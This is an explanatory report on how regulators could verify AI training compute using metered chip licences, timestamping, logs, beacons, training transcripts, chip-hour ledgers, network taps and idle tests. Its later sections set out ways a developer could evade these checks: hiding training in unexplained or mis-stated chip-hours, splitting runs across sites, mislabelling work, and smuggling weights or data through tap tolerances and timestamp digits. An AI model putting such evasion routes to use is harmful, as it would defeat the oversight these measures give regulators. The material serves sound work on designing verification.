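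Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If that chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the licence permits at most 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A regulator that has issued one licence to each of 10,000 such chips therefore knows that the licences permit no more than 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. This calculation doesn't require a date, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter. Petrie recommends comparing several meters inside the chip and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

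To prevent reuse, each licence has a number, and the chip accepts only licences with a higher number than any it has used before. The owner must not be able to rewrite the memory that stores the highest number used. Petrie suggests using one-way electronic fuses for this memory, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare.

A numbered licence doesn't show when the work was done, because the owner could receive it in March and first load it in September. Petrie recognises that owners might stockpile licences and suggests that regulators require signed evidence of use before they issue more.

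*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more robust version with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls an essential function and starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that nonce. Each operation the block performs reduces its allowance by one.

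The nonce prevents the owner from storing licences to use after a restart. It also sets an earliest possible date for the work, because the chip can't use a licence before the regulator has signed it. It doesn't set a latest date, because a chip that stays powered but idle keeps its allowance. Work permitted on Monday could take place on Friday or a month later.

### After a power cut

These substitutes for a clock each provide some evidence about a chip's use, but that evidence is incomplete if the power fails.

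| Substitute | What it can prove | What it can't prove after a power cut or reset |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter in permanent memory | The order of records | How long the chip was off, or the dates on either side |
| Time since boot | How long the chip has been on without interruption | How long it ran before the restart, unless an earlier signed reading survives |
| Fresh nonce | That the chip signed its answer after the challenge | What the chip did before the challenge, or why an earlier one went unanswered |
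| Licence limited by operations or cycles | The most work the chip could do under that licence | How much of the lost allowance the chip had already used |

A TPM preserves more than a simple boot counter, but its clock can also be unreliable after a sudden power loss. In TPM code published by Android, the time since power-on returns to zero at every start, and the longer-running clock is no longer marked "safe" after a disorderly shutdown. That clock may then repeat earlier values, so two records from different times could carry the same reading.

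Suppose the example cluster's 30 days of training include a power cut, and the chips sign their time since boot once a day. If the power fails just before a daily reading, almost 24 hours of work go unrecorded. The readings then account for only 29 days, or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

A verifier with its own clock can narrow down the missing time. If the first reading after the restart arrives 30 hours after the last one before the cut and shows that the chips have been on for two hours, they can't have worked unrecorded for more than 28 hours. Adding those hours gives an upper limit of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold lies between the two totals, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as power consumption, to tell whether the run crossed it.

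## How can a record be dated without trusting the owner's clock?

A record can be dated without the owner's clock by linking it to events the owner doesn't control. If an independent party received the record's hash at 13:05, the record existed by then. If the record contains a random number that nobody could have known before 12:00, it was finished no earlier than 12:00.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document existed before a given moment, its author has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe. Proving that it was finished after a given moment requires including something nobody could have predicted at that moment. For example, a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper, and if the photographer mails it tonight, the postmark shows that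 it existed by then.

In an earlier example, a developer made a 30-day run look like 28 days by dating the start a day late and the end a day early. The developer can't fake the end date if an independent party must receive a hash of the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters, or weights) by the claimed end date, because the checkpoint doesn't exist yet. If the run must also begin from a random value published at the claimed start, the developer can't have started a day earlier, because nobody knew the value then.

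### A signed token from a timestamp authority

The simplest way to show "no later than" is to have an outside company, called a timestamp authority, sign the record's hash together with the time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the standard procedure, better known as RFC 3161:

1. The prover hashes the record and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce.
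2. The authority checks that it recognises the function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the record.
3. The authority adds the UTC time and a serial number, then signs everything with a key it uses only for timestamps.
4. The prover checks the signature, hash and nonce, and stores the resulting token with the record.
5. A verifier can later hash the record again and compare the result with the hash in the token.

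The time in a token includes seconds and can include fractions of a second. The authority can also state how accurate that time is, so a verifier can treat the time as an interval.

An owner who controls the network can do less harm to a timestamp request than to a server that is setting its clock. Delaying the request only gives the record a later date than it could have had, and the timestamp token is still correct because the record existed by then.

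The verifier has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its care of the signing key. A thief could use the key to sign a token with any date, including one from years ago. Adams and colleagues therefore say that nobody can trust any token signed with a stolen key, even if the authority issued it before the theft. The authority's own list of genuine tokens, or a second token from a different authority, may help to identify forgeries. European law presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate, but this doesn't stop a thief from copying a badly guarded key.

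### Linking each timestamp to the next

A signature doesn't stop the authority itself from lying for a customer. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, solve this by making each certificate depend on the one before it. Certificate number n is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where t is the time, id the customer, y the hash of the customer's record and L the link to the previous certificate:

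Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

H is a hash function. Because each link contains a hash of the previous link, it depends on every earlier request.

Suppose a data centre receives certificate 500 at 13:05 and a hospital receives certificate 501 a minute later. The hospital's certificate contains the data centre's hash, so the service can't later help the data centre substitute a different record, because the new hash wouldn't match the one the hospital holds. The service also can't issue tomorrow's certificate today, because it would have to contain requests that nobody has made yet.

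The service tells each customer who came next, so a verifier can ask the hospital for certificate 501, then ask the next customer for 502, and so on. A dishonest service could still invent a chain of customers longer than any verifier would follow. Publishing a hash from the chain in a newspaper prevents this, because changing the chain's history would then require altering the copies in every library. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has used such a chain since 1995 and that its hashes have appeared in the New York Times.

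Haber and Stornetta also describe a method without a chain. The record's hash selects k customers at random, and each signs the date. To get a false date, the prover has to keep altering the record until its hash selects only accomplices. If half the customers are dishonest, this takes about 2^k attempts. That is about 10^12 attempts when 40 customers sign, which wouldn't stop a company with thousands of AI chips, and about 10^30 when 100 sign.

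### Merkle trees and public logs

Checking a chain can be slow, because the verifier may have to follow every link from the record to a hash it trusts. Bayer and colleagues replace the chain with a tree, now called a Merkle tree. For four records with hashes A, B, C and D, the service hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and then AB and CD to get the root, which it publishes. The owner of the third record can prove that the tree contains it by showing the record along with D and AB, from which anyone can recalculate the root. For a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

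Public append-only logs use such trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes logs of the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can search these logs for suspect entries. Whenever a log grows, its operator can prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log. At 15:00 it could build a tree in which a developer's new record appears to date from 13:05, and show that tree only to the regulator. The regulator would discover this by comparing its root with the one other people received. Independent witnesses can make this comparison routinely, by signing a root only if its tree extends the last one they signed. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes witnessing as part of the current version of Rekor, a public log for software signatures.

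A log mainly proves that it contains a record and in what order the entries arrived. *Rekor v2 GA*, an announcement from Sigstore, the project that runs the Rekor log, says that the log no longer returns signed timestamps, so users get them from a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore's signing certificates expire after ten minutes, so anyone who checks a signature later needs evidence that the signer made it within those ten minutes.

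Some logs return a signed promise to add an entry and add it later, within a "maximum merge delay". In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a message to a mailing list on certificate logs, Joyce (2018) found that the earlier standard was inconsistent about what had to happen within that period. The promise depends on the operator's word alone, so a careful verifier would take the date from the first witnessed root that includes the record.

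### Anchoring a hash in a blockchain

A blockchain is a chain of hashed blocks that many computers store and extend without a central operator. The paper that introduced Bitcoin cites both timestamping papers by Haber and Stornetta. To anchor records in Bitcoin, a service combines their hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root in a transaction. Changing that transaction later would mean redoing the computational work for its block and every block since.

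Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, but its timestamps are less exact. The computer that creates a block sets its timestamp. The timestamp must be later than the median timestamp of the previous 11 blocks, which is usually about an hour old, and other computers reject a block if its timestamp is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A block's timestamp can be about an hour too early, which makes the records in it look older than they are. A verifier who noted when the block arrived can date it to within minutes.

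| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | How fine the date is | If someone steals a key | If there are conflicting versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 token | The authority | A second or better | All tokens signed with that key become doubtful | No shared history exists to compare |
| Linked timestamps | Some other customers, or a published hash | The gap between neighbouring requests, or the day of publication | The thief can't insert a record into the existing chain | Other customers' certificates or the newspaper reveal the false chain |
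| Public log | The witnesses, and whoever supplies the time | The time between witnessed roots | The thief can sign a false root, but the witnesses won't | Comparing roots exposes the operator |
| Bitcoin | That nobody controls most of the network's computing power | Minutes if observed live, otherwise an hour or two | There is no central key to steal | The network usually settles on one version within about an hour |

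### Keeping old timestamps valid

All four methods depend on the hash function. If researchers find a way to produce two documents with the same hash, a prover could timestamp one and later show the other. The risk is greater here than in many uses of hashing because the prover writes the record and can prepare both documents in advance.

Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping the record again with a stronger method before the old one fails. The new timestamp must cover both the record and its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues point out that this doesn't help once the old hash function is broken, because the certificate would also fit a different document with the same hash.

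### Catching a time server that lies

A timestamp authority that gets its time from a bad server will unknowingly sign false dates. Roughtime, an experimental internet protocol, lets a client prove that a time server has given the wrong time. In *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), a client queries at least three servers run by different organisations, one after another. It sends the first server a random nonce and receives a signed reply with the time and a margin of error. It then hashes that reply with a new random value and uses the result as the nonce for the next server. The second server's signed reply must have come after the first because it depends on it.

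If the earlier reply gives the time M₁ with a margin r₁, and the later one gives M₂ with a margin r₂, then honest servers always satisfy

M₁ − r₁ ≤ M₂ + r₂

Suppose one server replies 15:00:00 and the next replies 12:00:01, each with a margin of three seconds. If both were right, the first reply came no earlier than 14:59:57 and the second no later than 12:00:04. The second reply came after the first, so at least one server is wrong. Anyone given the replies can verify the signatures and the order without trusting the client. The two replies don't show which server was wrong, but the other servers' replies may.

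A server that is three hours slow would go unnoticed if the client queried it first, because the later replies would have later times. The client therefore queries the whole list twice in the same order, so that the slow server also replies after the others.

Roughtime's error margins are whole seconds, which is accurate enough for most compute records. A device without a reliable calendar clock could use it to get the date, as long as the device's own counter shows the replies arrived promptly. A prover could also mix a record's hash into the nonce it sends, so that the signed reply would show the record existed by the time it gives.

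### Randomness beacons

To show that a record was made no earlier than a given time, the record must include a value that nobody could have predicted before then. A randomness beacon is a public service that issues such values at known times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed its beacon to publish 512 random bits every minute, with a signature and a link to the previous value. Another beacon, drand, combines contributions from a group of organisations so that no single member can calculate the next value in advance.

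A prover has no realistic chance of guessing a 512-bit beacon value, but a dishonest beacon operator could reveal one early. Hashing together values from two independent beacons protects against this as long as at least one is honest. A regulator could instead send its own nonce, but anyone else who relied on the date would then have to trust the regulator.

A record can be no older than the newest public value it contains, because the prover couldn't have used that value before it was published. The record could still be newer than that value. For example, a log containing a value from January could have been written in June, because old values remain public.

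### Making the value affect the computation

A beacon value pasted into a log dates only the log. A developer could train a model in March, write the log in June and include a June value. The log would really be from June, but the training would not. To date the training, the value has to change its result, in a way that a verifier can check:

1. Before the run, the developer sends an independent party a hash of the training code, settings and data.
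2. When the beacon publishes its next value, the training program hashes the value together with that earlier hash to get a seed, the number from which it derives its random choices.
3. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
4. During the run, the developer submits a hash of each checkpoint to a public log.
5. The verifier later selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them with the data in the order the seed requires, and compares the results.

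Training programs usually start from random weights and shuffle their data anyway, so using a public seed shouldn't make the model worse. Without the last step, the developer could ignore the seed and claim to have used it.

A single value at the start shows only that the whole run came afterwards. In a run that lasts weeks, the developer could take a new value every day and hash it with the latest checkpoint to determine the next day's data order. Each day's work would then have its own earliest possible date.

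### What a 65-minute window proves

Suppose a new run on the earlier example cluster of 10,000 chips derives its starting weights and data order from a beacon value published at 12:00. The developer submits a checkpoint's hash to a public log, which records it by 13:05. The verifier repeats enough of the training to be satisfied that the checkpoint depends on the beacon value as claimed.

This proves that the exact checkpoint existed by 13:05 and that all the training from the seeded weights to the checkpoint took place after 12:00. The training therefore lasted at most 65 minutes.

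The window also gives a minimum speed. If the verifier can confirm that the training took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, the average speed was at least

1.2 × 10^22 / 3,900 ≈ 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that requires at least 3,100 chips. A developer that declared only 2,000 such chips must have used others.

Several other conclusions might seem to follow from the window, but don't:

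| Claim | Why the window doesn't prove it |
|---|---|
| The training lasted 65 minutes | It could have taken 20 minutes on more chips |
| It began at 12:00 | It could have begun at 12:40 |
| The developer made the checkpoint at 13:05 | The file could have been ready much earlier |
| The declared chips did the work | The calculation gives the same result on other chips of the same type |
| The chips did nothing else | Other jobs leave no trace in this checkpoint |
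| Training ended at 13:05 | The developer could have continued from the checkpoint |

The result depends on the value having seeded the starting weights. If the value had changed only the data order, the developer could have loaded a model that had already trained for months and continued from there. The verifier would find nothing wrong with the 65 minutes it checked, even though most of the compute had been used before 12:00.

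The window is also only as exact as the times at its two ends. If the beacon and the log could each be a minute off, the true limit is 67 minutes. If the log's only date came from a Bitcoin block, the limit could be more than two hours.

### Training transcripts and weight snapshots

The developer chooses which checkpoints to submit, so it could leave out a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips make their own records. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the work, copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and calculates a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,000 snapshots a day.

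The prover keeps the copied weights. The hash either stays in protected memory on the chip or is signed and sent to a server that the verifier trusts. If the hash goes to the server, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges it, so the server can also record a "no later than" date. A hash stored only on the chip would need another source for its date.

A snapshot is a long list of numbers, so the prover must also explain how the training produced them. For this, Shavit requires a training transcript with the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and intermediate checkpoints. The verifier repeats selected segments of the training and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones. They won't match exactly because small hardware variations affect the calculation. To protect trade secrets, the prover first gives the verifier only hashes, and both sides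 later run the checks on a disconnected cluster that both trust.

The scheme's main weakness is that a prover might invent a false transcript that passes. Shavit builds on "Proof-of-Learning", a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help a developer prove it had trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the method. Verifying compute is harder still, because the prover has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computation for the forgery than for the original training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

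Dated commitments make forgery harder. If the prover logs a hash of its settings and data before training, it has to choose them before it knows what weights a later snapshot will contain. Shavit also mentions a simple lie, in which the prover claims that a snapshot shows only the random starting weights from before training. Seeding the starting weights from a beacon prevents this lie, because the verifier can calculate those weights and see that the snapshot differs.

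Requiring the prover to log its checkpoints as the run proceeds also gives a forger less time, because any false checkpoints must be ready by the same deadlines. A forgery that needed twice the computation of the 65-minute run would take 130 minutes on the same cluster and miss the 13:05 entry. A prover with enough undeclared chips could still finish in time.

Committing to the training data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model often learns from its own attempts, so the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the method to this case. The developer could log each batch as the model generates it, but the developer would then have more opportunity to choose data to suit a forgery.

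Some later systems avoid repeating the training by relying on a trusted platform or secure hardware. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model itself, then hashes and signs a record of the data, settings and result. Customers can't run their own code on it, so they can't interfere with the record. The prototype supports only approved types of classification and regression, not the training of large language models. The paper also reviews Atlas and Laminator, which rely on trusted execution environments, and AICert, which uses a TPM. A developer that ran such a platform itself would be vouching for its own records, so it would still need an outside timestamp and an attestation of the software.

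### A true date on a false record

A correct date doesn't make a record true, whichever timestamping method is used. A developer could write that a job used 5,000 chips when it used 10,000, and get a valid token for that record within a second. The timestamp authority can't detect the false figure because it sees only the record's hash.

The developer could also timestamp several versions of the same day's log and later show whichever one is most convenient. RFC 3161 tokens don't identify the customer, so the tokens alone don't reveal how many versions exist. A regulator could require each developer to link its records in a single numbered chain and submit the latest hash every day. The developer then couldn't remove an entry or choose between versions, although it could still add a false entry. Bayer and colleagues recommend such a chain for laboratory notebooks, where the exact sequence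 of entries matters.

Early timestamps nevertheless limit when a developer can lie. Haber and Stornetta observe that a company often learns which documents are incriminating only long after writing them. If it routinely timestamps all of them, it will be too late to change them by the time it has a reason to. In an earlier example, a developer decided on day 20 to extend a run past the European threshold. With daily timestamps, it could no longer reduce the hours recorded for the first 19 days. But a developer that had planned to exceed the threshold secretly could still have falsified the log from the first day.

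To catch that developer, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log. Repeating part of the training can reveal that a checkpoint required more computation than the log shows, and a snapshot from a chip can reveal a job missing from the log. Power readings or hashes of the data centre's network traffic could also contradict the log, provided someone other than the developer controls the measuring equipment.

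## Can dated records show that no undeclared training took place?

Dated records can't completely show that no undeclared training took place, because they can't rule out training on chips the verifier doesn't know about. For the known chips, they can set an upper limit on how much undeclared training could have happened, and with good supporting evidence that limit can be low. Most of the systems that would supply this evidence are still only designs.

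### A ledger of chip-hours

A list of declared jobs can't show that nothing else ran. Compute accounting instead starts with all the time the known chips had available and subtracts everything the prover can explain. If the prover has declared everything, then over any period

known chips × elapsed hours = declared work + idle time + failed time

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their approach to checking AI treaties on this kind of accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They prefer to count chips because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months.

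The example cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose its operator can explain 7.0 million:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Declared jobs | 6,500,000 |
| Idle | 300,000 |
| Failed or restarting | 200,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The unexplained time could therefore hold

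200,000 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

of undeclared training. That is less than 3% of the European threshold for systemic risk, but above the 10^23 FLOP mark for a general-purpose model. On a fleet of 200,000 chips, a gap of the same percentage would be 4 million chip-hours a month, and two months of it would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

A prover could easily inflate the time it records as lost to failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's published figures for training its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 144 failures in a month. If each one stopped all 10,000 chips for just over eight minutes, the failures would take up 200,000 chip-hours, and a prover could plausibly blame the whole gap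 on them. A verifier would want a dated entry for each failure, which it could compare with the checkpoints and restarts before and after it.

### What dates add to the total

A monthly total can balance even if some of its entries are false. Suppose the prover secretly uses 200,000 chip-hours and counts another 200,000 twice, by listing the same chips under two jobs. The ledger still adds up to 7.2 million. To find the double counting, the verifier has to compare the entries chip by chip and hour by hour.

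For example, one log might assign chips 1 to 4,000 to job A until 18:00 on 12 March, while another assigns chips 3,001 to 7,000 to job B from 15:00 that day. Together they count 1,000 chips twice for three hours, adding 3,000 chip-hours that never existed. If both logs are accurate to within a minute of UTC, a genuine handover could look like an overlap of up to two minutes, but not three hours. But if one log used local time, every handover could show a false gap or overlap of an hour or more.

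Cloud providers can also divide one chip among several customers. The customers' shares must then add up to no more than one chip at any moment.

Dates also show how the missing 200,000 chip-hours are distributed. They could be the whole cluster for 20 hours, 278 chips for the whole month, or thousands of short pauses. A hidden training run would fit easily into either of the first two. Pauses of a few minutes are much less useful for training, because the hidden job would have to load its weights and save its progress each time.

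### Records signed by the hardware

So far, the prover has supplied every entry in the ledger. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips themselves could sign workload certificates, which record what code and data produced a particular model or output. With secure boot, the chip's approved software could issue a certificate for every job, so the prover couldn't leave one out.

To account for all of a chip's running time, a verifier would also need certificates that state the chip-hours used and a reading of the time since boot, signed by the chip. If the chip has been on for 720 hours and its certificates cover 700, the verifier knows that they leave out 20 hours. Because a restart resets the time since boot, the verifier would also need regular readings dated by its own clock.

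A limited, open-source version of workload certificates exists, but Baker and colleagues only outline the comprehensive version. They doubt that current chips are secure enough for it, citing an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

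Under the FlexHEG proposal, separate guarantee processors would do this job. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how these processors could combine their signed claims into a summary, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The processors could also confirm that a particular set of devices had never trained a model above a threshold.

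Such a summary could show, for example, that 10,000 listed devices trained no model above 10^25 FLOP between 1 and 30 March. Both dates would need to be trustworthy. The devices would also need a record of how much compute had already gone into any model that arrived from elsewhere. Otherwise, a developer could evade the check by doing half of the training on other chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices could stop working unless their owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A verifier could collect receipts on the same schedule.

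### Hashing the traffic in and out

To avoid relying on the AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every data link between the data centre and the outside world. Network taps in the gateway copy the traffic and hash its contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the original data. Later, the verifier can choose any hash and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic.

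An optical splitter sends each side a copy of the hashes, and the copies arrive at practically the same time. Each side records the arrival time with its own clock, so neither has to trust the other's. If one side later moved a record to a different day, its list would no longer match the other's.

The less traffic each hash covers, the more precisely its arrival time dates the work. In one example from Cankaya and colleagues, a hash covers 150 packets. One answer fills 120 packets and the next fills 70, so the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. If a hash covered a month of traffic, the verifier would have to repeat a month of computation to check it, and the arrival time would date the work only to within that month.

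The taps can support compute accounting indirectly, because if the verifier confirms enough of the declared work, the cluster can't have had time or capacity for much else. But a tap doesn't detect a hidden job whose results stay inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop such results from leaving, and they assume that guards and sensors keep the prover from getting them out another way.

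Some information could still get out through the taps. Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, so the checks have to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use this allowance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The example cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. Exactly repeatable calculations would close this channel, and recent software comes close to providing them.

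Storage is a smaller problem. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the taps in a larger system for agreements between rival states. The prover adds a manifest describing what the hashed traffic contained between consecutive timestamps, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier can then test any entry against the hashes.

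Training is harder to monitor this way than inference (running a finished model), because most of its traffic passes between chips inside the data centre. Cankaya would either monitor the perimeter of the whole training cluster or tap the much faster internal links, probably by random sampling. The draft also proposes simulating how busy the hardware should have been and comparing that with the work it produced, but gives little detail on how to do this.

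### Testing whether a chip is idle

A chip the prover has declared idle should produce no certificates and hardly any traffic, so the verifier needs another way to test the claim. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried four tests that don't require trust in the chip or its host computer. In each, the verifier sends a fresh puzzle and times the answer with its own clock.

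Three of the tests are puzzles that the chip must solve, which takes longer if it is already busy. One requires searching for a hash with a rare property, another requires a calculation whose steps must run in sequence, and the third requires multiplying large matrices, which is also most of the work in training. On an Nvidia T4, a much smaller chip than the H100, Monfared and colleagues timed 300 hash puzzles under each of three conditions. A language model that used about 2 GB of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one that used about 9 GB delayed them more. Matrix puzzles on an H100 showed a similar pattern. Running these puzzles continuously uses extra power and slows legitimate work.

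The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's fast memory with random data, then asks at random moments for a hash that depends on the data and a new nonce. Across 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's slower memory. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit alongside the test data, so it forced some of the data out of the fast memory and caused a clearly visible delay.

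Each memory test began after a random wait of 0 to 120 seconds, so a test came about once a minute on average. The tests used little extra power and barely slowed other work, but they kept 60 GB of memory occupied, so they are better suited to chips that should be idle than to chips in full use.

A correct and prompt answer shows that some chip of the right model held the data, but not which one. A prover could let a spare H100 answer for a busy one. If the verifier tested all 10,000 chips at once, each spare could answer for only one of them, but the prover might have many undeclared spares. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a busy chip. They describe the results as signs of activity, not proof of what a chip computed.

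| Design | Source of the time | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Chip's time since boot, compared with the verifier's clock | Limited version exists; comprehensive version only outlined |
| FlexHEG receipts | Protected clock in each device | Proposed |
| Network taps | Both sides note when the hashes arrive | Designed; many of the components are on sale |
| MIRI system | Both sides note when the hashes arrive | Working draft with open questions |
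| Timing and memory tests | Verifier's clock | Prototype tested on T4 and H100 chips |

The network taps are less speculative than the table might suggest. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has yet tested the full AI design against a state trying to defeat it.

### Checking a random sample

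Repeating all of a cluster's work would take another cluster of similar size, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share p of the records is false, and a check always recognises a false record. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

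If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%. Cankaya's draft gives the results for other sample sizes:

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
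| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

Suppose each record in the example covers one chip-hour and the prover disguises the hidden 200,000 chip-hours as other work. Then 2.8% of the records are false, and 107 checks would have a 95% chance of catching the prover.

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger cluster needs no more checks to find the same share of false records. But that share represents more computation on a larger cluster. On a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of a year's chip-hours could provide about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

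The compute needed for checking depends on the size of each record. Repeating 3,200 separate chip-hours takes 0.04% of the example cluster's monthly capacity. If the smallest piece of work the verifier can repeat is a ten-second training step on all 10,000 chips, 3,200 checks take about 89,000 chip-hours, or 1.2% of monthly capacity.

Some checks could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya estimates, for inference only, that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

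The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and can't change them afterwards. It also assumes perfect checks. If checks detect only half of the false records examined, the probability for 3,200 checks falls from 96% to 80%. A software bug or hardware fault might also cause a check to fail, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate failures.

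Sampling can find false records but not omitted ones, because the verifier can't draw a job that the prover left out. The ledger is still needed to show whether any time is missing.

### Ways around the ledger

Unknown chips don't appear in the ledger. A secret cluster the same size as the example would cross the European threshold in 29.3 days, and the declared cluster's ledger would still balance. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate task, for which they suggest tracking chips from the factory, protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies. They point out that a sensible cheat will choose the part of the system where detection is least likely. If hiding chips is easy, better timestamps on the known ones will hardly improve the chance of catching a violation.

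A prover can also hide work by understating utilisation. Suppose a declared job took 5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but the prover claims it took 6.67 million at 30%. The ledger would still account for every hour, but the extra 1.67 million chip-hours could be used for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training, more than eight times as much as the visible gap in the example.

To catch undeclared training during a declared job, the verifier has to know how fast that job should have run. Cankaya expects that repeating parts of the job could show how much of the chips' capacity it used. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing power readings with the power the job should use, but they list predicting both utilisation and power use as an open research problem.

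Splitting a run across sites or reporting periods can keep each gap small. If a verifier tolerates a 5% gap each month, the example cluster could use 360,000 chip-hours a month for a secret run and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months. Ten such clusters working together could reach it in about two months. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps from all sites and periods, using the same time scale and a unique identity for each chip. Baker and colleagues also suggest stricter limits for each type of violation, such as half the overall limit, so that two small violations can't combine into one large one.

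Records can also mislabel the work, even when the chips and hours are correct. A developer could label training as inference to keep it out of a training total, or label inference as training to hide its use of a model it had agreed not to deploy. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used readings such as power, memory and temperature to tell training from inference. Repeating the computation would be stronger evidence, since a developer may be able to disguise the readings.

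Reinforcement learning makes it harder to label compute as training or inference, because it mixes the two. Cankaya argues that even correct figures for total training compute, or for the split between training and inference, would not show whether a state has followed rules on how it may use its models.

### What precise times reveal

A verifier might ask for the exact time of every training step, but those times could expose trade secrets. If a step on the example cluster takes ten seconds, it uses about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. A competitor who guessed that each step processed 16 million tokens could use the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token to estimate that the model has 410 billion parameters. The times of restarts and short trial runs would also show how often training failed and when the developer tried something new.

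Daily totals reveal much less than a detailed log and are enough to count chip-hours, but they can't show overlaps within a day. The prover could instead keep the detailed log private, give the verifier its hash, and open selected entries only inside a secure facility.

Timestamps can also carry hidden messages. Suppose a device records time to the nanosecond, but the other side can check it only to the millisecond. Whoever controls the device can then choose the last six digits freely, which hides about 20 bits of data in each timestamp. Thirteen timestamps could carry a 256-bit encryption key. At a thousand timestamps a second, the device could leak about 216 MB a day.

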